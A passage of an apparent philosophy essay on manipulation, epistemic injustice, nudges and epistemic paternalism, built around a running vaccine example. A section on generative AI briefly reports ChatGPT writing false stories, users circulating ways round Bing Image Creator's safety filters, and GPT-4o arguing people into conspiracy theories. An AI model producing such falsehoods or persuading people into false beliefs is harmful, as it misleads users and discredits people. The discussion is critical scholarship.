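Fricker takes her central case of testimonial injustice from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in 1935. Tom Robinson, a young black man, is on trial for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. Whoever beat her led with his left fist, and a childhood accident had disabled Tom's left arm, so he can't have done it. The prosecutor asks why he used to do odd jobs for Mayella without pay, and Tom says he felt sorry for her. The all-white jury won't accept a black man's pity for a white girl. He loses whatever trust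 they had in him, and they find him guilty.

Fricker stresses that the jurors really believe Tom is guilty. Racial prejudice leads them to give his word less credibility than the evidence warrants, so he can't pass on what he knows. She calls the injustice systematic because the same prejudice affects the rest of Tom's life, including his work and his dealings with the law.

Hermeneutical injustice concerns the concepts people have for understanding an experience. Carmita Wood worked in Cornell University's nuclear physics department and left because a professor kept making sexual advances to her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she couldn't get the official to understand why she had left. A group of women then planned a public meeting about such behaviour, which had no name, and decided to call it "sexual harassment". Until then the professor had lacked the concept too, but only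 Wood was worse off without it.

*Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker, 2017) traces this injustice to hermeneutical marginalisation, in which a group has had less chance than others to shape the concepts everyone uses, so the official could have listened patiently and still not understood.

Tom loses his freedom and Wood loses her benefit, but Fricker thinks testimonial injustice also does a primary harm that doesn't depend on such consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* links this harm to the value of a person's identity as a knower. Fricker explains it by distinguishing informants from mere sources of information. A colleague who tells you it is raining is an informant, while her wet coat is only a source of information. The jurors treat Tom more like a source of information. They study his behaviour for signs of guilt, such as his running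 away, but they won't take his word for anything.

Gaile Pohlhaus Jr. has objected that people in Tom's position aren't treated quite like objects, because others recognise that they can think but let their thinking count only where it's convenient. This describes route B well, because Ben relies on Dana to reason properly about three reports but won't let her reason about the fourth. Route C is closer to Fricker's description, since Ben uses the pictures to produce a reaction.

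But the resemblance isn't enough to make Ben's conduct an injustice. Fricker allows that we can stop treating a habitual liar as an informant without wronging them, because we have good reason to stop. So we also need to know why Ben treats Dana as he does.

### The case for testimonial injustice

Ben never asks Dana what worries her about the vaccine or what she would make of the fourth report. He assumes she would reason badly. Fricker uses the term "pre-emptive testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice keeps people from asking for someone's views. She discusses Elizabeth Anderson's example of a list of expert witnesses that nobody has updated for years. The courts keep calling the same white men, and other experts never get the chance to speak. Dana could say that Ben silenced her in a similar way by deciding in advance that her opinion wasn't worth having.

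Testimony is something a speaker offers, but Ben is trying to change what Dana believes, not judging what she says. A defender of this reading can reply that people use the same capacity for reason to weigh evidence as to pass on knowledge. If Ben thinks Dana can't read a report sensibly, he is unlikely to give her opinion of it much weight.

Fricker resists extending the concept of testimonial injustice to manipulation, saying that the absence of deliberate, conscious manipulation is "definitive" of it. In the film of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Ripley encourages Greenleaf to think of Marge as a hysterical woman in love, so that he will ignore her suspicions. Greenleaf does Marge a testimonial injustice because he sincerely misjudges her, but on Fricker's account Ripley does not, because he knows that she is right.

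A case can also be mixed, however. Ben might sincerely underrate Dana because of a prejudice, and deliberately manipulate her because he underrates her. His misjudgement could then still be a testimonial injustice. Whether Ben's case is mixed in this way depends on why he hid the report.

| Ben's reason for hiding the fourth report | Does he do Dana a testimonial injustice? |
|---|---|
| She has panicked over several reports like it | No, he has evidence about her |
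| He honestly confuses her with a cousin who panics easily | No, it is an innocent mistake |
| He thinks everyone who doubts a vaccine is a fool | Yes, an incidental one |
| He thinks women can't be rational about medicine | Yes, a systematic one |
| He respects her judgement but wants to be sure of the result | No, he doesn't underrate her |

The third row follows Fricker's example of journal referees with a dogmatic prejudice against a certain research method. She thinks they do a testimonial injustice to researchers who use the method, even though the prejudice isn't about race or sex and doesn't affect them outside science. She calls such cases incidental, but says they can ruin someone's career or even their life. So even if Ben has no prejudice against any social group, another kind of prejudice could still make this a case of testimonial injustice.

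A more serious objection is that prejudice can't be what makes manipulation wrong in general. Ben does the same thing to Dana in every row of the table, and if he meets Breakey's conditions, he manipulates her in all of them, but only two rows involve testimonial injustice. Prejudice can make manipulation worse, and can explain why a manipulator targeted one person rather than another.

On route C, the opponents in the photographs may have the best claim to have suffered a testimonial injustice. If Ben chose pictures of opponents who belong to a religious minority that Dana already dislikes, he would be using her prejudice much as the prosecutor uses the jurors' prejudice against Tom. The opponents are wrong about the vaccine, so Dana is right to disbelieve them about that. But she might later disbelieve them when they are right about something else, and then she would be in Greenleaf's position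 and Ben in Ripley's.

### The case for hermeneutical injustice

Suppose Dana finds the fourth report and confronts Ben, who answers that everything he told her was true. She has to agree that he didn't lie, and she can't think what else to accuse him of. Breakey's term "rational manipulation" dates only from 2023. Without a concept like that, Dana may conclude that she has nothing to complain about, or make a complaint that nobody understands. People whose partners attacked their memory must have had similar trouble before "gaslighting" became a familiar word.

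This reading is most convincing when the people exerting the influence also control the vocabulary. For example, a warehouse company might convince its workers that their work is safe by showing them accident figures from only the good months. The company calls this "safety engagement", and its complaints form has a box for false statements but none for selective ones. If the workers did not help write the form, and people like them have little say in public discussion of work, their difficulty is much like Wood's.

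Lacking a concept isn't enough for injustice, though. Before the discovery of germs, nobody could properly understand infectious disease, but this wasn't because anyone had excluded the sick from medicine. Almost everyone, including powerful people, lacked Breakey's concept before he introduced it. Dana's lack of it is unjust only if it is connected with her group's exclusion.

Having the concept doesn't prevent the wrong either. If a friend hid a report from Breakey, Breakey would know exactly what to call it when he found out, but he would still have the same grievance as Dana.

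Fricker also says that hermeneutical injustice is never simply deliberate. A hearer who understands but pretends not to is doing something different, though related. Ben can take advantage of a gap in Dana's concepts, but he doesn't create one by hiding a report. Hermeneutical injustice better explains why some people are easy to manipulate, and why others dismiss their complaints, than what the manipulator did wrong.

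### Riley's case against a programme of nudges

In *The Beneficent Nudge Program and Epistemic Injustice*, Riley (2017) accepts that nudges can respect autonomy and that some are permissible, or even called for. But he doubts that a government may adopt a general programme of nudging people for their own good.

Riley worries about critical reason, which includes people's capacity to deliberate and argue with one another about what their ends should be. Someone uses this capacity more in asking whether the town should depend so heavily on cars than in working out the cheapest way to insure a car. Riley introduces the term "reflective incapacitational injustice" for putting some people at a disadvantage to others in acquiring this capacity or having opportunities to use it.

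His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In a world like ours, nudges typically carry a risk of epistemic injustice, including this kind.
2. Those who run a nudge programme would rely on a general principle, such as Cass Sunstein's "First Law" of behaviourally informed regulation. This holds, roughly, that nudges are usually the right response when people's predictable errors make markets work badly for them.
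3. People would take that principle to justify an indefinite number of nudges, including many that lead to reflective incapacitational injustice.
4. So it isn't enough to show that nudging can be permissible, or to defend nudges one at a time.
5. We should therefore oppose any such programme until someone shows that it is compatible with epistemic justice.

An example may help explain why he judges the whole programme rather than each nudge. Suppose a town wants its residents to save energy and eat better. In the richer districts, officials hold meetings and answer questions. In the poorer districts, few people come to meetings, so officials use defaults and cheerful posters instead. No single poster does much harm, so an inspector who checked each one separately would approve them all. But after ten years, the poorer residents have had far less practice in questioning officials than the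 richer ones. The officials may then take the poorer residents' silence as proof that posters are all they can cope with.

The complaint in this example is comparative, so "injustice" seems the right word for it. If the town had put up posters everywhere and held no meetings, everyone might have lost something, but no district would have been at a disadvantage to another.

Riley's first and third steps are partly predictions that could be wrong. A sensible default might save people hours of paperwork and leave them more time to argue about politics. Enabling nudges could strengthen critical reason by removing distractions. Defenders of nudging can also ask why the burden of proof should fall on them, since companies will keep influencing people even if governments stop. Riley's conclusion is conditional, however, so a government could try to answer him by nudging every district alike, publishing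 what it is doing, and leaving disputes about ends to open debate.

The argument would apply to a health ministry that adopted route C as its standard way of dealing with people who doubt vaccines, but not to Ben, who is one man talking to a friend.

### Defining manipulation by injustice

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, proposes a closer connection between manipulation and injustice. He holds that someone's behaviour, which includes their beliefs and other mental states, is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the relevant way. He is defining what it is to be manipulated, which he thinks can happen even when nobody acts manipulatively.

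Klenk supports the account with a version of *Othello* in which Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Iago's scheming then gives Othello a true belief, but Othello could still complain, as Dana does, that he arrived at it in a bad way. Klenk thinks the fault lies in how the belief was formed, so its truth makes no difference.

Klenk doesn't count every effect of an injustice as manipulated. Klenk borrows Enoch's example of a hostage locked in a cellar with almost nothing in it but a piano. She starts playing to pass the time and comes to love it. Her captor's crime is part of how she came to love playing, but she could have developed this passion in similar circumstances without any injustice, so Klenk says it isn't manipulated.

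His account seems to give Dana what she wants, but only because he uses "injustice" very broadly, to mean the violation of any right or entitlement, however trivial. He thinks even flirting may involve a minor injustice. He thinks manipulators are negligent about revealing reasons to people, and he counts this negligence as an injustice in itself. Gibert would object that we still need a right we can state without mentioning manipulation.

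The definition also seems to cover too much. If a robber threatens Dana with a knife, he violates her rights, and this explains why she hands over her purse. Most people would say he coerced her, but on Klenk's definition he seems to have manipulated her. Klenk accepts a similar result about a city whose low underpasses keep some residents from reaching the beach. He says the city's architecture manipulates them, though it would be more natural to say it blocks their way.

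Klenk mainly aims to show that technology can leave people manipulated even if it has no intentions. Hermeneutical injustice helps his argument because it can affect someone's beliefs even when nobody is currently perpetrating it. In his example, a recommender system leads users to false beliefs and so contributes to violating their entitlement to the truth, if they have one. He admits that nobody may be to blame for some of the results, but says we can still question those who design and deploy the technology.

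### What widening the concept costs

Following David Coady, Fricker now extends her concept to include distributive epistemic injustice, in which someone gets less than a fair share of a good such as education, information or expert advice. If Ben showed Dana's brother all four reports and Dana only three, she might have a complaint of this kind. If he hid the fourth report from everybody, it is harder to see how her share would be unfair.

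Other philosophers have extended testimonial injustice to cases where people give a speaker too much credibility. Suppose police manipulate a suspect into a false confession, and a jury then trusts the confession more than anything else he says. On this view he suffers a testimonial injustice, because the jury believes him only when his own judgement has been overridden. Something similar could happen to Dana if Ben, after using route C, told her sister that even Dana had looked into the vaccine and changed her mind. He would be presenting a belief he had arranged as if Dana had reached it independently.

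*Moral Wrongs, Epistemic Wrongs* (2025) describes epistemic injustice as a global failure of recognition that attacks a person's normative standing. This account is close to Congdon's idea that knowers deserve respect, and it could cover Dana's case even if Ben has no prejudices.

Fricker warns that the discriminatory kinds of epistemic injustice, which include both of her original ones, are useful categories only if they stay narrow, because the concept was meant to pick out misjudgements that well-meaning people easily miss. If it covered every unfair manipulation, it would no longer distinguish Greenleaf's sexism from Ripley's manipulation. These two wrongs also need different remedies. Greenleaf might treat Marge better if he noticed his own sexism, but Ripley had already noticed it and exploited it. Neither remedy would have been enough for Wood, since hermeneutical injustice tends to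 persist until people are more equal in general.

One argument for widening is that the victim may not care whether the manipulator was prejudiced. Dana objects to the way Ben treated her, whatever led him to do it, but she can already express this by saying that he wronged her as a knower. Calling it an injustice as well suggests that hers is the same kind of case as Tom Robinson's, which is true only if Ben was prejudiced or her group's exclusion played some part.

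### Epistemic injustice in generative AI

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, apply Fricker's two kinds to systems that produce text and images. They divide each kind in two:

- **Amplified testimonial injustice.** A model repeats prejudiced claims from its training data. In a January 2023 test, ChatGPT went along with 80 of 100 requests for false stories, including one that the grieving parents of the Parkland school shooting were paid actors.
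- **Manipulative testimonial injustice.** People deliberately use a model to discredit someone. Users of the website 4chan circulated instructions for getting round the safety filters of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator to make white supremacist images.
- **Hermeneutical ignorance.** A model misrepresents experiences it has no adequate way to interpret. The image generator Midjourney produced group selfies in which Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors all beamed like modern Americans.
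- **Hermeneutical access injustice.** A model gives some groups worse access to information. GPT-3.5 reported more deaths from Israeli airstrikes when researchers asked in Arabic than when they asked in Hebrew.

These examples involve models from 2023, so they illustrate the categories better than they measure what today's systems do.

Kay and colleagues' manipulative category departs from Fricker, and they acknowledge that it adds intentional falsehoods to a subject that has mostly concerned unconscious bias. They would count Ripley's conduct as testimonial injustice. The extension is less of a problem than Fricker might fear, because they distinguish deliberate abuse from amplified bias and propose different remedies. They suggest watermarks and automated fact-checking for fabricated content, measures that would do little about a prejudice a model had learned in training.

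Their category also includes the opposite tactic of dismissing real evidence as fake. A candidate for Congress in Missouri falsely claimed that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake. A genuine witness becomes easier to discredit once people know that convincing fakes exist.

In all these cases of manipulation, the person whom the falsehood discredits suffers the testimonial injustice, and the audience is in the jurors' position. So are the people whom GPT-4o argued into conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments. If a theory slandered people like the Parkland parents, the parents would suffer the injustice, while the participants' complaint would be that someone had misled them.

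None of the four categories clearly covers an assistant that flatters a user into a true belief. Access injustice might apply if the assistant treated groups differently, for instance by giving the trial data to people who asked about the vaccine in English and only reassurance to people who asked in Kurdish. Everyone might end up with the same true belief, but only the English speakers could check it.

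### When "injustice" adds something to "wrong"

Someone judging a particular act of influence can ask four questions.

1. Did prejudice affect whom the manipulator chose, or how? One way to find out is to ask whether he would have shown the evidence to someone from a different group.
2. Did the method work, or escape complaint, partly because people like the target have had little say in the concepts and rules everyone uses?
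3. Has the influence left some people with less information, or less chance to reason for themselves, than others have?
4. Does the same prejudice or exclusion hold the target back elsewhere, for instance at work or in court?

If the answer to each of the first three questions is no, calling the manipulation an "injustice" adds only emphasis. A yes to any of them is a reason to use the word, though the manipulator may not be the only one responsible. The fourth question helps distinguish systematic injustice from incidental injustice.

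If Ben hides the report only because he wants to be sure of the result, and would have hidden it from anyone, he wrongs Dana without doing her an injustice. He can put most of it right by giving her the report and apologising. A health ministry that explains the trials in rich districts but uses route C in poor ones has more to put right. Besides apologising for the pictures, its officials would have to start holding meetings in the poor districts and answering people's questions there.

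## Judging manipulation of desires, emotions and choices

So far Ben has tried only to change what Dana believes. Most manipulators want people to do something, as Irving did with Tonya. A manipulator can get his way by causing a false belief, for instance by lying about a car he is selling. But if he can also do so while leaving all his target's beliefs true and well supported, then the wrong in manipulation can't always be a wrong to the target as a knower.

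Suppose Dana now accepts that the vaccine is safe, and Ben wants her to spend Saturday helping at a vaccination clinic. She has promised to help her sister move house that day, and she knows that the clinic has plenty of volunteers. She correctly thinks she should say no.

### Looking for a false belief

Ben could try to guilt-trip Dana by saying he had always thought she cared about other people. If this convinces her that patients will go without injections because of her, he has given her a false belief, which is a familiar complaint. But she can feel guilty without believing this. Some people are afraid on planes even though they know flying is safe, and Dana may feel guilty even though she knows nobody will go without an injection.

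Advertising can affect desires in the same two ways. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes an advertiser who tells no outright lies but tries to create the impression that owning a certain car will make someone the epitome of youth, vigour and sex appeal. A viewer who believed this would be mistaken. Many viewers would laugh at the claim if anyone stated it, but some of them would still want the car.

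Tom Sawyer's trick with the fence, which Greenspan discusses as a possible case of benign manipulation, is easier to classify because his friends' desire to paint depends on a false belief. Tom has to whitewash the fence and pretends to be enthusiastic about it. His friends think he enjoys it, so they want to paint too, and soon they are paying him to let them.

Nagging and emotional blackmail needn't involve any false belief, since Dana can correctly expect that Ben will keep asking or sulk for a week.

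A default setting can work in several ways. Suppose the clinic's newsletter form has a pre-ticked box for a monthly donation of five pounds, and Dana signs up without unticking it. She may not have noticed the box, and so wrongly think she has signed up only for news. She may have taken the tick as a recommendation, as Levy would expect. Or she may have noticed it, decided to cancel the donation later, and never got round to it. In that last case, she could pay for years without having any false belief about the donation.

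So we can't tell from a tactic's name whether it corrupted a belief. For example, two people can leave the same box ticked, one because the form misled her and the other because cancelling is a nuisance.

### Noggle's ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions

One way to extend the epistemic account is to show that emotions and desires can go wrong in much the way beliefs do. Noggle's trickery account already sets these ideals: beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, attention should go to what matters, and a person should most want to do what she believes she has most reason to do. Noggle compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, and holds that someone acts manipulatively if he tries to move another person's levers away from what he himself takes to be their ideal settings.

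Noggle illustrates fit with a cancelled picnic. Mary has to drop out, and Peter is reasonably sad about it. Paul dislikes Mary and tries to make Peter angry with her instead. Both emotions can be responses to the same disappointing fact, but anger would be appropriate only if Mary had treated Peter badly. So Paul can lead Peter to feel an inappropriate emotion without telling him anything false about the picnic.

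In another of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack knows that Jill's employer is considering layoffs, and he reminds her of this because anxiety will make her easier to bully. Her anxiety fits the facts, since she might lose her job. But it is irrelevant to the decision about the holidays, and it draws her attention away from what is relevant.

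Both standards have close parallels in belief. An emotion that doesn't fit is rather like a false belief, and one that makes the wrong thing stand out is like a red herring in an argument. A defender of the epistemic account can therefore say that feeling guilty involves seeing oneself as having done something wrong. If Ben makes Dana feel guilty for keeping a promise to her sister, he distorts how she sees her conduct, even if she would deny having done wrong. This also explains why some guilt trips seem fair. If Dana had promised to work at the clinic and then dropped out to watch television, guilt would be the right response, and Ben might only be helping her to feel it.

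Noggle accepts that consequence. If someone describes starving children vividly because he thinks his listener isn't as sad about them as she should be, Noggle calls this non-rational counselling, not manipulation. The same technique becomes manipulative when the speaker tries to make her sadder than he thinks the facts warrant.

The epistemic account is harder to apply to desires. Some philosophers think that to want something is for it to seem good to you. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight, and likewise the car in the advertisement might look wonderful to a viewer who knows it is ordinary. On this view, the advertiser has distorted how things seem to her, which is at least close to misleading her.

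Noggle's ideal for desire is different because it depends on the person's own judgement, not on the real value of what she wants. Suppose the car would suit Dana very well, but she believes she would be better off with a bicycle. An advertisement that makes her want the car gives her an accurate appearance of value. But by Noggle's standard her desire is faulty, because she now most wants something she thinks she has less reason to choose.

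Noggle's example of conditioning shows why the difference matters. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and before long he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle thinks conditioning can create a desire like this without making the person believe there is a reason to move. Calling the desire an appearance, so that the hallway had come to seem good to Skinner, would show that the students wronged him as a knower only if it meant more than that he wanted to stand there.

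Noggle himself thinks manipulation wrongs people as rational and moral agents. He says rational agents aim to have true beliefs and reason from relevant information, and equally to be moved to act on their conclusions. Emotions matter to people as moral agents because emotions attach them to whatever they care about. On his view, thwarting any of these goals treats someone as less than a person. Only some of them are goals of a knower, so Noggle can explain what is wrong with manipulating desires and emotions, but he does it by treating knowledge as one part of agency.

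The theory's reliance on the manipulator's own standards is more controversial. It implies that Ben isn't manipulating Dana if he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty, however unreasonable he is. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* notes that this is meant to preserve a parallel with lying, since someone who honestly says something false isn't a liar. Noggle applies the rule even to a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears, whom he would condemn for racism but not for manipulation.

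The rule makes manipulation hard to detect. To decide whether Smith manipulated Jones into a rage, we would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. If we dropped the rule and asked only whether Jones's anger fits the facts, honest mistakes could count as manipulation. Yet Ben didn't seem to wrong Dana when he misread a table despite taking reasonable care.

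### Giving in with open eyes

Now suppose Dana feels no guilt and has no false beliefs, but Ben keeps asking until she agrees. She knows what he is doing and why. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) uses nagging and peer pressure as evidence against the idea that manipulation is always deceptive or hidden, since the target often sees exactly what is happening and gives in anyway.

His 1996 theory can explain some of these cases. In one, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, and Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. Gretel already knows what he wants, so he is playing on her sympathy, not informing her, to make his preference count for more than it should. If she chooses the Chinese restaurant because she feels sorry for him, her attention has gone to the wrong thing. But she might feel no sympathy and choose it because she can't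 face an evening of sulking.

Noggle has since proposed an explanation that would cover Gretel's weariness as well as her sympathy. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (Noggle 2020), he argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts from weakness of will, or akrasia, meaning against her own judgement of what is best to do. In his book *Manipulation* (Noggle 2025), he develops this idea into what he calls the Mistake Account, which holds that all ordinary manipulation induces a mistake. Trickery gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, and pressure gets her to make a choice that she herself thinks is the wrong one.

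This fits the clinic case well. Dana thinks she should keep her promise to her sister. Saying yes to Ben brings immediate relief, and she won't face the consequences until Saturday. By the fifteenth request, she wants the relief enough to agree to something she still thinks she should refuse.

It is less clear that all pressure works by inducing a mistake. Suppose that, on Dana's own scale of how bad things are, letting her sister down is a 10 and a week of Ben's sulking is a 4. If she gives in to avoid the sulking, she makes a mistake by her own standards. If Ben instead threatens to reveal a secret, and that would be a 50, giving in is sensible, but Noggle can call this coercion. Now suppose Ben wants her to do the washing-up when it is his turn. The washing-up is a 2 and the sulking is still a 4, so when she does the washing-up, she is right by her own standards. Ben hasn't coerced her,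 because she could put up with the sulking. He also hasn't induced a mistake, yet this looks like emotional blackmail as much as the first case did.

Noggle could answer that Dana is making a long-term mistake, because every time she gives in, Ben learns that sulking works. That may often be true of couples and friends, but this answer won't help if she will never see him again after this week. Alternatively, Noggle could deny that the washing-up case is manipulation and find some other fault in it, such as unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it remains to be seen whether people will accept the claim about weakness of will, and cites Cohen's doubts.

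Even if the claim is true, it doesn't obviously help the epistemic account. When Dana gives in, her judgement about what to do is correct and well supported, but she doesn't act on it. Calling this a mistake groups it with false belief, but a category that includes both covers more than failures of knowledge.

One could resist this conclusion by appealing to Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates argues that nobody knowingly acts against their own judgement. People who seem to do so have misjudged how much a nearby pleasure is worth, much as nearby objects look larger than distant ones. If he is right, Ben's nagging makes the relief of saying yes look bigger than it is, and Dana's belief is corrupted after all, because for a moment she thinks that agreeing is best. Most people who have given in to a temptation will doubt that it always happens like this. One could test the idea by asking Dana,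 as she agrees, whether she thinks she is doing the right thing. If she says "no, but I can't stand any more of this", there is very little reason to think that Ben has corrupted her beliefs, as the epistemic account requires.

The Mistake Account also has to explain why Dana may feel that Ben has violated her. Noggle traces the badness of manipulation to the badness of mistakes. But if Dana had gone to the clinic because she misread her calendar, she would have made a mistake and broken the same promise, and she would have nobody to resent. Some of the wrong must come from what Ben did to cause the mistake.

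A manipulator can also get someone to do the right thing. Suppose Dana has no promise to keep and should help at the clinic, but she goes only because Ben made her feel guilty about something irrelevant. Renzo's account allows for this case. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks a manipulator may aim to get someone either to fail to do what she has reason to do or to do it for the wrong reason. The second aim is the equivalent, for action, of route C, where Dana held a true belief for bad reasons.

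### Choices that don't pass through belief

The donation that Dana never cancels poses a different kind of challenge, because Ben doesn't pressure her and the clinic needn't have misled her. The ticked box may change what she does without first changing what she believes, which is how Piedrahita and Vermaire see opt-out organ donation. Levy disagrees, because he thinks nudging someone's behaviour nearly always means changing their attitude to some proposition. For example, Dana might take the ticked box to mean that most subscribers donate.

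*Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer 2023) gives a more detailed explanation of how defaults work. Parmer thinks nudges depend on people's dispositions to decide by simple rules. One such rule, the Status Quo Heuristic, is to do nothing if you don't know enough to make an informed decision. The ticked box is a nudge for Dana if it puts her in a position to use this rule. It nudges her if she concludes that she doesn't know enough to decide, and she performs a nudged action if she then leaves the box ticked because of the rule.

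On this explanation, the default does involve Dana's belief that she can't make an informed decision yet. But that belief may be true, and doing nothing may be a good rule to follow. Parmer concludes that people can reason well while being nudged. He adds that this creates its own danger, since designers can rely on people's good reasoning to serve the designers' ends. If the clinic ticked the box because it knew that cautious people leave forms as they find them, it would be taking advantage of Dana's caution without corrupting her beliefs.

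Piedrahita and Vermaire end by contrasting influence on beliefs with direct influence on behaviour. Someone whose beliefs a nudge has changed may still run her own life, but she does so using information that another person arranged for her, which threatens her autonomy much as deception does. Direct influence on her behaviour may hardly engage her reason at all. The danger then is that someone else controls her like a puppet, a threat they compare to coercion.

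They offer this as a general suggestion and don't develop it, and the second comparison is imperfect. A robber makes it dangerous to refuse, while Dana can cancel her donation in a minute. Coercion also usually engages the victim's reason, since she hands over her purse for the sensible reason that she would rather live. The default resembles coercion in that someone else's plan determines what she does, and her own view makes little difference. In another respect, nagging is closer to coercion than a default is, because it makes refusing unpleasant.

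Influences on belief and on behaviour are also not always separate. For instance, whether a doctor cites survival rates or death rates may affect whether a patient consents by affecting whether he thinks the operation is safe. The complaint is then about the influence on his belief, even though it also changes what he does. Piedrahita and Vermaire would also judge direct influences on behaviour by a version of their proportionality test, asking whether the effect on what someone does is greater than her practical reasons explain. Their general theory of nudges is therefore about practical reasons as well as reasons for belief.

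Some manipulation does not interfere even with the target's reasoning about what to do. In an example from Joel Rudinow, a man named Smith wants a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith tells her that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that she will have to admit him. Half an hour later he is back with policemen who think they have talked him down from the tower, and she admits him.

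Smith deceived the policemen, but the officer knew what he was doing because he had told her. She probably made the right decision in the new circumstances, and she has no false belief, misplaced emotion or weakness of will. In 1996 Noggle preferred to call this "maneuvering" rather than manipulation, and compared the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse. In 2021 he treated it as situational manipulation, which changes someone's circumstances but not her psychology. He added that redrawing electoral districts can change the winner without changing anyone's vote.

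### Three verdicts on the epistemic account

The boldest view is that the epistemic account covers all manipulation. Its defenders must either find an epistemic fault in each apparent case of manipulation or deny that it is one.

| What happens to Dana | What a defender of the boldest verdict has to say |
|---|---|
| Ben invents a shortage of volunteers, and she feels guilty | He misled her |
| She knows there is no shortage but feels guilty anyway | Her guilt misrepresents what she has done |
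| She wants the car but thinks it a waste of money | The car falsely appears valuable to her |
| She gives in to nagging and knows she shouldn't | Her judgement slipped for a moment, or this isn't manipulation |
| She never gets round to cancelling the donation | This isn't manipulation |

The answers become less believable further down the table. One could still hold that pressure and inertia wrong a person as a knower by counting anyone who responds to reasons of any kind as a knower. But "knower" would then mean the same as "agent", and the claim would no longer be about belief or knowledge in particular.

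A second view is that the epistemic account covers one kind of manipulation, which works on belief and perhaps on emotions that misrepresent things. Pressure and inertia would be other kinds, with other explanations. This view fits most of the cases and resembles the disjunctive definitions of manipulation as either trickery or pressure. But it gives no reason for calling all of these things manipulation. The encyclopedia advises accepting such a split only reluctantly, after a serious search for something they have in common.

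Sorting acts into kinds also works badly when one act belongs to two of them. Ben might invent a shortage of volunteers and then sulk when Dana hesitates. Greenspan thinks that manipulation is typically partly deception and partly coercion, without fitting fully into either category. This isn't true of every case, since Ben could sulk without deceiving Dana or deceive her without sulking, but such mixtures are common.

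The third verdict handles mixed cases better. On this view, wronging someone as a knower is one of several wrongs a manipulator may commit, and a single act can involve more than one. Ben wrongs Dana as a knower by inventing the shortage, and by sulking he punishes her for a decision that was hers to make. The verdict also allows for minor epistemic wrongs, as when an advertisement misleads a viewer slightly but persuades mainly by association.

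The third verdict has problems too. It explains no better than the second why people use one word for all these tactics, and anyone who accepts it must also explain the other wrongs. Gibert would say that those wrongs infringe independent rights, and the penalty Ben attaches to refusing may be a good example. But someone can accept the third verdict without accepting Gibert's view, because the verdict leaves open whether manipulating a belief is wrong in itself.

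It is still the most plausible of the three, and accepting it does little damage to the central argument, whose conclusion was only about manipulating people into beliefs. It also better explains what Ben has to put right. If he admits that he invented the shortage, Dana will know the truth about the volunteers again, but she can still ask him to stop sulking.

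## Correcting a false belief by argument, nudge or training

Ben could have left Dana's beliefs about vaccines alone, since correcting them wasn't his job. Doctors, teachers and health ministries often can't do that. They can explain the evidence, nudge people towards the true belief, or train them to judge such evidence for themselves. Explaining takes time and sometimes fails, nudging may wrong the person, and training is slow and doesn't reach everyone.

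Suppose Dana takes her fear of the vaccine to her doctor, who has ten minutes to spend with her.

### Whether to interfere at all

The doctor needs a special excuse to leave out evidence or arrange it to sway Dana, but not to answer Dana's questions. Slanting the evidence this way is epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they believe.

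The standard example comes from Alvin Goldman's article *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991). Courts keep evidence about a defendant's character from jurors because they are likely to give it too much weight. A juror who hears that an alleged burglar once stole a car may stop listening to his alibi. Goldman agreed that people should reason from all the evidence they have, but denied that others must therefore give them all the available evidence. Fratantonio (2024) points out in *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?* that the rule plausibly exists for the defendant's benefit too. That makes it a weak precedent for a doctor who wants to withhold evidence from a patient for the patient's own good.

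Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended such interference more generally in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013). He argued that people overrate their own judgement, so those who most need help are often the least willing to accept it. He thought interference was justified if the epistemic reasons for it didn't conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones, and if it was very likely to improve some people's beliefs without making anyone's worse.

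A paternalist who corrects one belief can't easily be confident that nobody's beliefs will get worse. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, observes that pieces of evidence interact, so steering one belief can disturb others, and the paternalist has to know an unusual amount to predict the result. Suppose a ministry plays down the rare heart inflammation a vaccine can cause. A man who has chest pain a week after his injection may then not think to mention the injection to anyone. Although the ministry has made his view of the vaccine's overall safety more accurate, it has also made him less accurate about his chest pain.

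Emma Bullock (2018) asks why improving people's beliefs would justify interfering with them. If better beliefs are valuable because they make people's lives go better, epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism and needs the same justification. If they are valuable in themselves, that value seems too small to justify overriding someone's wishes. Few people would think, for example, that a doctor may trick Dana just to correct a mistake about the capital of Australia. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, also finds it hard to see what makes the practice epistemic.

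Dana's doctor cares about Dana's belief because she cares about Dana's health, so she can accept that her paternalism is the ordinary kind. But then she has to respect Dana's right to make an informed decision, as with any other treatment. A ministry trying to stop an epidemic has another reason to interfere, because unvaccinated people can infect others. Protecting those others isn't paternalism, and it may justify more interference than paternalism can.

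Even someone who cares only about Dana's beliefs may object to hiding evidence from her. Pritchard, in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, is broadly sympathetic to Goldman but looks beyond his focus on truth. If understanding matters too, a doctor who withholds a report may leave Dana worse off even if her belief becomes more accurate, because she may understand the subject less well. Aird (2022), in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, calls the practice "a sword without a hilt" because it might have worked against irrational beliefs about Covid-19, but nobody could have used it without serious risks.

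### Explaining the evidence well

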